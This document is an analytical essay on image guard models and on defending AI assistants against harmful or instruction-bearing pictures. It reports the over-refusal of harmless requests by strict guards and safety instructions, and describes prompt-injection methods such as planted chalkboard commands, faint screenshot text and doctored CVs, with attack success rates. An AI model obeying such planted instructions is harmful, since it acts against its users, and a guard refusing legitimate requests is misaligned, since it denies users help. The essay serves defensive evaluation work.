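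A guard model's rules and reasoning are less likely to help when its visual encoder fails to register the hidden message. If the encoder loses a slur formed by the rooftops of a snowy village, a rule against slurs can't recover it, and the guard will reason only about the village. He et al. built JudiAct on Qwen3-VL-4B and froze the visual encoder during training, so training did not change the encoder's ability to register concealed patterns. Tu et al. had found that Qwen3-VL-4B could read about 1% of concealed hate messages.

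Training the whole model doesn't solve the problem if the training set lacks pictures with hidden messages. Wang, Zhu and colleagues updated every parameter of their guards in the first stage of training. But to choose the training pictures, they used CLIP to compare more than 200 million candidates with thousands of written descriptions of unsafe scenes, and kept only those with a cosine similarity above 0.3. CLIP would place the village with the concealed slur close to other villages, so the filter would probably have removed it. If it had survived, GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o would have labelled it, and the researchers kept only labels on which both models agreed. GPT-4o could name only about 6% of the messages in Qu and colleagues' pictures, so the most likely label is "safe". This selection and labelling would then have left the new guard unable to detect the hidden messages that the older models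 miss.

Developers could avoid this by adding concealed patterns to the training data, as Li and colleagues did when they retrained an encoder, or by giving the guard processed copies of each picture. Either might work, but the same changes could also help a conventional moderator. A guard also doesn't solve the problem of missing inputs, because it can judge a photograph on page six of a report only if the application sends it that page.

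### A thousand harmful items in a million

Test sets often contain about as many harmful items as harmless ones, and real traffic does not. Precision, the share of flagged items that are actually harmful, depends heavily on the mix. If π is the share of all items that are harmful, R is recall and F is the false-alarm rate, then

precision = πR / [πR + (1 − π)F]

Suppose a platform receives a million sets of pictures, of which 1,000 carry a harmful meaning that no single picture shows, so π is 0.001. When Lv and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on sets of this kind, its recall R was 75.61% and it passed 93.73% of the safe sets, so its false-alarm rate F was 6.27%. At those rates, it would catch about 756 of the harmful sets (0.7561 × 1,000) and wrongly flag about 62,600 of the harmless ones (0.0627 × 999,000). Its precision would be 756 / (756 + 62,600), or about 1.2%.

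| System | Harmful sets caught | Harmful sets missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderator, pictures joined | 164 | 836 | about 34,800 | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 756 | 244 | about 62,600 | 1.2% |
| MiShield-8B | 920 | 80 | about 97,500 | 0.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 941 | 59 | about 327,200 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, pictures joined | 641 | 359 | about 90,500 | 0.7% |

Claude Opus 4.6 would catch 185 more harmful sets than GPT-5.4 but raise about 264,600 more false alarms, or roughly 1,430 for each extra catch. That might be acceptable if a flag only triggers a second automatic check, but almost no platform could handle the extra work if each flagged set goes to a human reviewer. OpenAI's moderator raises the fewest false alarms in the table, but it catches so little that it still raises about 212 for each real catch, compared with about 83 for GPT-5.4.

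Lv and colleagues included the safe sets in this test as controls, to check whether a model would read a sinister story into innocent pictures. Ordinary holiday albums may cause fewer false alarms, and an unusual platform may have more, so the counts illustrate the arithmetic but don't forecast any platform's workload. The recall figures also measure detection of implied meanings, not of instructions addressed to a model.

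By the same formula, half of GPT-5.4's flags would be right only if false alarms fell to about 756 in 999,000 harmless sets, or one in 1,300. A test with 287 safe sets is far too small to confirm a rate that low. Even if a guard wrongly flagged none of the 287, its true false-alarm rate could still be about 1%, which would mean nearly 10,000 wrong flags in this example.

### Time and lost help

Researchers mostly report processing time in seconds per item. Xu and colleagues report an average over 1,000 pictures, and He and colleagues report a median over 32 inputs. Because the teams used different tasks and probably different hardware, only large differences between their times are meaningful.

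| System | Seconds per item | A million items, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| NudeNet, a conventional classifier | 0.034 | 9 hours |
| SafeVision, verdict only | 0.065 | 18 hours |
| Azure's moderation service | 0.211 | 2.4 days |
| SafeVision, with explanation | 0.313 | 3.6 days |
| SingGuard, fast | 0.43 | 5 days |
| SingGuard, hybrid | 0.67 | 8 days |
| JudiAct | 4.47 | 52 days |
| GPT-4o, used as a guard | 5.01 | 58 days |
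| SingGuard, slow | 7.28 | 84 days |

A company would process many pictures at once, so the last column measures computing work rather than waiting time. A guard isn't always slower than a conventional moderator. In Xu and colleagues' test, the conventional moderator Q16 took 0.56 seconds, longer than SafeVision took with an explanation. Writing text takes up most of a guard's time. SingGuard's slow mode takes about 17 times as long as its fast mode, but its average accuracy under changed rules is only about two points higher. Seven seconds is also a long wait when an assistant has to screen a picture before answering a simple question, such as which city it shows.

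Hybrid mode is a compromise. The guard first gives a quick verdict y₀, and the program computes its confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to the two possible words:

s(y₀) = p(y₀) / [p(safe) + p(unsafe)]

If the confidence score s(y₀) reaches a chosen threshold, the guard stops there. Otherwise it works through the rules. This gets most of the slow mode's accuracy in less than a tenth of the time. But if the encoder misses a concealed slur, the picture would probably look like an ordinary village scene to the guard, which would give a wrong answer with high confidence and never start reasoning. *SingGuard* warns that the confidence score may be unreliable on unfamiliar content.

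Running a cheap moderator before the guard has a similar drawback. If the guard examines only what the moderator flags, the pair's recall can't exceed the moderator's. With OpenAI's moderator in front, even a perfect guard would catch at most 164 of the 1,000 harmful sets. To catch more, the operator would have to send the guard at least some of the pictures the moderator passed, and the moderator passes nearly all pictures.

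False alarms also deprive users of help they should have received. He and colleagues put several guards in front of the same assistant and scored the final answers users would receive. A strict guard, GuardReasoner-Omni-7B, raised the average score on five tests of harmful requests from 76.5% to 92.7%, but lowered the average on four tests that also reward useful help and attention to context from 67.2% to 47.8%.

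JudiAct did better on the second group, at 69.8%, and reached 86.2% on the first. It can allow a request, allow it with a warning or restriction, ask for clarification, or refuse. With the street photograph, a guard that can only block has to refuse an innocent question about the city because of what someone wrote on a chalkboard, whereas one that can restrict the answer might let the assistant name the city and ignore the writing. He and colleagues didn't test that case, and JudiAct's F1 score for choosing the warning action on requests was 76%, so it would sometimes choose wrongly.

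### When the guard reads the instruction too

A conventional image classifier can't follow instructions written on a chalkboard in a picture. A guard model might, because it receives its policy and the picture in one sequence and shares the weakness that David C described in language models. Training the guard to follow policies could make this worse, because it rewards the guard for changing its verdict when the rules in its input change. The guard therefore needs some way to distinguish the operator's rules from any others.

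There is little direct evidence on how often this happens with pictures. *Omni-UBench* shows that wording strongly influences guards, but it mostly makes them more cautious, as with the harmless pictures that models flagged 46% of the time on average. Text that makes a guard pass something it would otherwise flag would be more worrying. One result hints at this effect, though it comes from typed prompts. MiniCPM-o 4.5, a general model, caught 3% of a collection of attack prompts from the web, and 99% after Wang, Chen and colleagues trained it as a guard. They think the training keeps models from being distracted by the instructions they are supposed to assess. But the untrained model could also have missed the prompts because it didn't consider them harmful, and the training data came from the same benchmark. The training also raised the model's false alarm rate on harmless pictures with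 suspicious wording from 4% to 19%.

The design of a guard can limit the damage. JudiAct records the facts of a case in a step that leaves out the rules, then checks that record against the original picture and the policy. It picks its verdict by comparing the probabilities of a few permitted labels, so a command in a picture can't make it write an arbitrary reply, although the command could still shift those probabilities. A guard also needs no access to email or money. If it followed an instruction in a picture, the immediate result would be a wrong verdict, which is much less harm than an assistant with those tools could do. However, the verdict would be wrong on exactly the pictures the operator had installed the guard to catch.

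## Should an image filter be responsible for hidden instructions at all

Hidden instructions can do more harm when an assistant follows them than when an image filter does, because the filter only returns a wrong verdict, while the assistant may do something the user can't undo. Suppose the chalkboard in the street photograph has an instruction to forward the latest email to a stranger, and the assistant looking at the photograph can use the user's inbox. The operator could screen the photograph, train the assistant to ignore such instructions, or make the email program hold the message until the user approves it. The large AI companies do some of each, so the dispute is mostly about which safeguard to rely on when the others fail.

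### The case for screening

An image filter is the only one of these safeguards that works when the operator can't retrain the model and the harm, such as a false answer, involves no action. The operator can also update the filter in days, without changing the model or its tools.

The best numbers for this position come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, which describes probes that inspect tool results before the model acts on them and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction. In a test on coding tasks, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. The probes cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 9.26% to 2.05%. But with 200 attempts, the attacker still succeeded at least once in 18 of the 40 scenarios, down from 31 without the probes.

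The result is weak evidence about Fable 5.1 itself, because another of Anthropic's classifiers, which looks for cyberattacks, had rerouted 95% of the answered requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. None of the attacks succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly.

Screens also differ in how much protection they add. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 as a browser agent (a model that operates a web browser for the user), 8.0% of attacks succeeded against the model alone. The company's older safeguards reduced that only to 7.6%, while its improved ones reduced it to 1.4%.

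Companies that sell image moderators make only modest claims for them. In its moderation guide, OpenAI offers its scores only as signals for a developer's own policy. It suggests, among other responses, intervening with accounts that submit flagged content. That makes sense for someone who keeps uploading gore, but if a street photo happens to include instructions written on a chalkboard, it would punish the photographer instead of the person who wrote them.

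Leaving the decision to the application is a large concession, but a sensible one, because the application knows what the user asked for and what the assistant can do.

### The case for training the model

The model has the user's question as well as the picture, so it is in a better position than the filter to distinguish a worksheet from a chalkboard. If the model could reliably read the writing in a picture without following any instructions in it, it wouldn't matter that the filter had missed them.

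OpenAI trains its models to resist malicious instructions while carrying on with their legitimate task, using an automated attacker called GPT-Red to write the instructions. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model withstood 99.79% of indirect injections in an internal test, up from 96.23%. In a comment that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced, Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" and said this excited him more than any of its other test scores. Anthropic's card for Opus 5 also lists resistance to prompt injection as the largest improvement in the company's tests of agent safety.

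Both companies have used a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, which collects attacks that worked in public competitions. The attacks try to make an agent leak or destroy data, or move money without permission, while it is coding, using software tools, or operating a computer through its screen. Each score below is the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts.

| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts | Source of the figure |
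|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |

The companies' figures are only roughly comparable. OpenAI's figure for Astra is for a version with safeguards on, while Gray Swan tested the Claude models without protections specific to prompt injection, though other classifiers were running. OpenAI and Anthropic have both since released newer models. Google has disclosed less, and VentureBeat found that Google's model card for Gemini 3 gave a relative improvement but no absolute rates.

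None of these scores isolates instructions in pictures. The closest is the one for operating a computer through its screen, because agents usually do that from screenshots. It is also where Fable 5.1 did worst. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 4.1% of the time there, compared with 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use. Most screenshots contain ordinary legible text, so even this figure says little about faint writing or words formed by a scene. Faint writing is a real concern, since researchers at the browser company Brave have shown that nearly invisible commands in screenshots can get past text-based filters, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. (The picture tests in OpenAI's card use harmful requests from users, not instructions planted by someone else.)

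Models that control a screen have very quickly become more resistant to prompt injection. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, hugobowne's summary of Anthropic's results, gives a single-attempt rate of 0.43% for Claude Mythos Preview a few months later.

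An attack success rate near zero can still be fragile. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of a larger population, the true rate could be as high as about 2.3%. The Decoder also gave Opus 5's score on Gray Swan's benchmark as 2.0% after 15 attempts, but the later card gives 4.8%, after Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reports. Some of the change may come from the classifiers around the model, but a model's measured resistance clearly depends on which attacks people have thought of so far.

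Both companies use other safeguards in addition to training. Anthropic runs its probes, and OpenAI requires approval for some actions. In effect, both concede that the model will sometimes follow hidden instructions.

### The case for limiting the damage

David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, expected training to reduce prompt injection but not to end it. According to The Decoder, OpenAI admitted in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved, and PYMNTS quotes the company calling it a "frontier security challenge". After looking at the results for Opus 4.6, SuperAlign advised developers to assume that an agent will eventually follow a malicious instruction if the attacker is patient.

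The argument is stronger at scale because, as Anthropic points out, an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarises them. A single attack on Fable 5.1 works about 0.1% of the time on Gray Swan's benchmark. If that rate held for real attacks, about one agent in a thousand would obey.

If some agents will obey hidden instructions, the operator can still restrict what they are able to do. Blockchain News describes OpenAI's version of this with the analogy of a support worker who can issue refunds only up to a cap enforced by the company's software. A mechanism called Safe Url checks for attempts to send data from a conversation to a third party. It either shows the user the data that would be sent and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer. A similar check in an email program would show the user the stranger's address before the message was sent.

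This kind of safeguard works whichever of the four explanations is right, because the email program requires approval no matter how the command got past the moderator.

Limiting an assistant's actions helps only when the harm requires an action that the operator has thought to restrict. In David C's example of the doctored CV, the recruiter asked the assistant to score CVs, so there is no forbidden action to block. A photograph that makes an assistant give false medical advice would pose the same problem. People who have to approve every email may also stop reading the requests, so these limits still depend on the model rarely being misled.

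Some limits work only if the model follows them, unlike a refund cap, which separate software can enforce. For example, OpenAI gives its agents a written confirmation policy that tells them when to stop and ask the user, such as before a purchase. OpenAI tested the policy on office tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. It cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unintended outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, but GPT-6 Astra's only from 3.4% to 3.0%. With the policy, Astra made fewer unauthorised transactions (4.3% instead of 6.8%) but leaked data about as often as before. These tests measured carelessness more than obedience to planted commands, but they show that a safeguard can lose most of its measured benefit as the model improves.

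### Whose refusal was it

When a product with a filter refuses a harmful request, the filter usually gets the credit, although the model might have refused anyway. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, separated the two. Their method is simple. A guard that blocks a request returns a fixed message and the model never answers, so anyone running the test can count the guard's blocks by searching for that exact message. An AI judge then counts the model's own refusals among the requests that the guard let through. If B is the number of blocks and R the number of refusals by the model, then

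guard's share = B / (B + R)

They placed WildGuard, a text-only guard, in front of two open vision-language models, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B, and sent 100 harmful requests in each condition. In one condition, the request was in a picture and the typed text only asked the model to answer the question shown. In the other two, the user typed a disguised version of the request, and the guard received either that version or, unrealistically, the plain request behind it.

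| What the guard read | Guard's blocks | Model's refusals | Guard's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the typed placeholder; the request was in the picture | 0 | 91 (InternVL3), 36 (Pixtral) | 0% |
| The disguised request, as sent | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | about 1 | 99% |

The 99% figure can't occur in a real product, because a user who disguises a request doesn't also supply the plain version. It can easily occur in research. Zhang and colleagues found that a widely used benchmark stores the two versions side by side without labeling them, so a tester could give the guard the wrong one by accident. Apart from a gap in their own measurements, they found no published result that this mistake had inflated. They devised their analysis after collecting their first results, but then registered predictions and confirmed them on 20 new sets of responses.

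For pictures, the figure that matters is the guard's 0% block rate. With the guard in place, InternVL3 refused 91 of the 100 requests in pictures, but the guard blocked none of them because it never received any picture. Reporting only the 91 refusals would make it look useful. For the same reason, it blocked none of 200 harmless requests in pictures. GuardReasoner-VL-7B, a guard that does accept pictures, brought the total to 100 refusals and produced 99 of them itself.

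Blocking a large share of requests doesn't necessarily prevent many harmful answers, though. Without any guard, InternVL3 gave harmful answers to only 8 of the pictured requests, so GuardReasoner-VL's 99 blocks prevented at most 8 harmful answers. With Pixtral, which gave 60 harmful answers without a guard, the same guard blocked 98 requests and cut the harmful answers to 2. It also blocked 11 of 100 ordinary harmless requests in pictures, and 81 of 100 harmless ones that researchers had chosen because they look dangerous.

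In all of these tests, the user asks for something harmful and nobody has hidden an instruction from them, so the percentages don't carry over to the chalkboard. A company could still apply the same method to injected instructions, using responses it has already stored.

### Filters that advise the model

Besides blocking a picture or letting it through, a filter can pass it on with advice for the model. The system in *SHIELD* (Ren, Dras and Naseem, 2025) does this. A classifier assigns the picture and text together to one or more of 45 categories of harmful request. If several apply, the system follows the strictest rule. It then adds guidance to the user's message on what the model should and shouldn't do for that category, along with an instruction to refuse, to steer the answer towards something safe, or to proceed normally.

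Like JudiAct, such a system might let the assistant name the city and ignore the chalkboard. But it would first need a category for planted instructions, because the existing categories describe harmful requests.

Ren and colleagues tested SHIELD with five open models on 100 requests from each of five datasets. They sorted the answers into refusals, harmful answers, and meaningless ones.

| Model | Harmful answers, before and after | Meaningless answers, before and after | Refusals, before and after |
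|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 68% → 56% | 17% → 16% | 15% → 28% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 71% → 52% | 9% → 9% | 20% → 39% |
| Qwen2 | 57% → 60% | 12% → 5% | 31% → 35% |
| Qwen2.5 | 63% → 61% | 12% → 5% | 25% → 34% |
| Llama 3.2 | 6% → 12% | 73% → 36% | 21% → 52% |

The paper's abstract describes a consistent reduction in harmful answers, but only the two LLaVA models show a clear one. Llama 3.2 gave twice as many harmful answers with guidance as without it. Its output had been mostly nonsense, and guidance replaced much of that with refusals and a little with compliance.

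SHIELD did worst on requests written in pictures, the kind that matters most here. It cut LLaVA-1.5's harmful answers to typed requests from 37% to 0%. When the requests were written in pictures, no model's rate of harmful answers fell by more than about four points, and Qwen2's rose from 66% to 86%. Ren and colleagues say the classifier reliably detected the unsafe content in those pictures. If so, the models received the right guidance but didn't follow it.

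Zhang and colleagues found something similar with a standing instruction to check every request for harm before answering. They sent disguised harmful requests to four commercial models, first as text and then as the same text with a picture of it attached. The table averages their results for two kinds of disguise.

| Share of answers judged harmful | Text, no safety instruction | Text and picture, no safety instruction | Text, with safety instruction | Text and picture, with safety instruction |
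|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49.5% | 44.5% | 9% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 34.5% | 38% | 10% | 11% |
| GPT-4o mini | 56.5% | 47% | 6.5% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 45.5% | 46% | 25% | 42% |

For Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the safety instruction worked about as well with the picture as without it. For the two smaller models, it lost much of its effect with the picture, even though the picture contained nothing new. The models are older, and the request was also in the text both times, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if the request appeared only in the picture. Still, an operator who writes "ignore any instructions in images" into an assistant's standing instructions shouldn't assume it works without testing it on pictures.

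Such instructions can also make a model refuse too often. In a related test, Zhang and colleagues wrapped the same safety instruction around harmless typed requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 91% of them, up from 11%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 14%, up from 3%.

### When a layer can go

Anthropic argues that its probes and its check on outgoing actions work at different points, so an attack has to defeat both independently. How much protection this gives depends on whether the safeguards fail on the same attacks. Let F mean that the filter passes a hidden instruction, M that the model follows it, and A that the limits on actions allow the result. Then

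P(harm) = P(F) × P(M | F) × P(A | F and M)

The middle term is the chance that the model follows an instruction that the filter missed, which a test of the model alone doesn't measure.

Suppose a filter catches 80% of hidden instructions and the model would follow 5% of them. If the two fail independently, the model follows 1% (0.2 × 0.05) of all the instructions. But if the filter catches only crude instructions that the model would have ignored anyway, the model still follows 5% and the filter has prevented nothing. Shared failures can also help, because the model can't follow an instruction that is too faint for either system to read.

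So neither a filter's recall nor its share of the refusals can show whether an operator needs it. The operator has to run the whole product twice on the same pictures, with the filter on and with it off, and compare how often harm gets all the way through:

benefit of the filter = P(harm with it off) − P(harm with it on)

Anthropic's coding test is close to this for its probes, since it includes results with the probes off and on. For Claude Sonnet 5 without extended reasoning, the attacker succeeded in 0.15% of attempts with the probes off and 0.20% with them on. On that evidence alone, the probes give Sonnet 5 no protection in coding. Removing them would still be rash, because the attacker had trained against earlier Claude models and might find new weaknesses if it trained against Sonnet 5.

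A convincing test would therefore let the attacker adapt to the product with the filter off. It would include both openly printed and concealed instructions, give the assistant the tools it has in the product, and count how many ordinary tasks users complete in each condition. Showing that the rate of harm is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 independent trials without a single failure, because the true rate could still be about 3/n after n trials with no harm. The operator would have to repeat the test after changing the model, since the same guard prevented 58 harmful answers in front of Pixtral and 8 in front of InternVL3.

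The same comparison works for the other safeguards. A tester could check whether approval requests are still necessary by counting how often the assistant tries to send an email it shouldn't, using a dummy inbox so that no real email goes out. Nobody appears to have published such a test for instructions hidden in pictures. If an operator ran one and found no benefit from filtering, it could switch off the filter's category for instructions and keep the others, such as nudity and gore.
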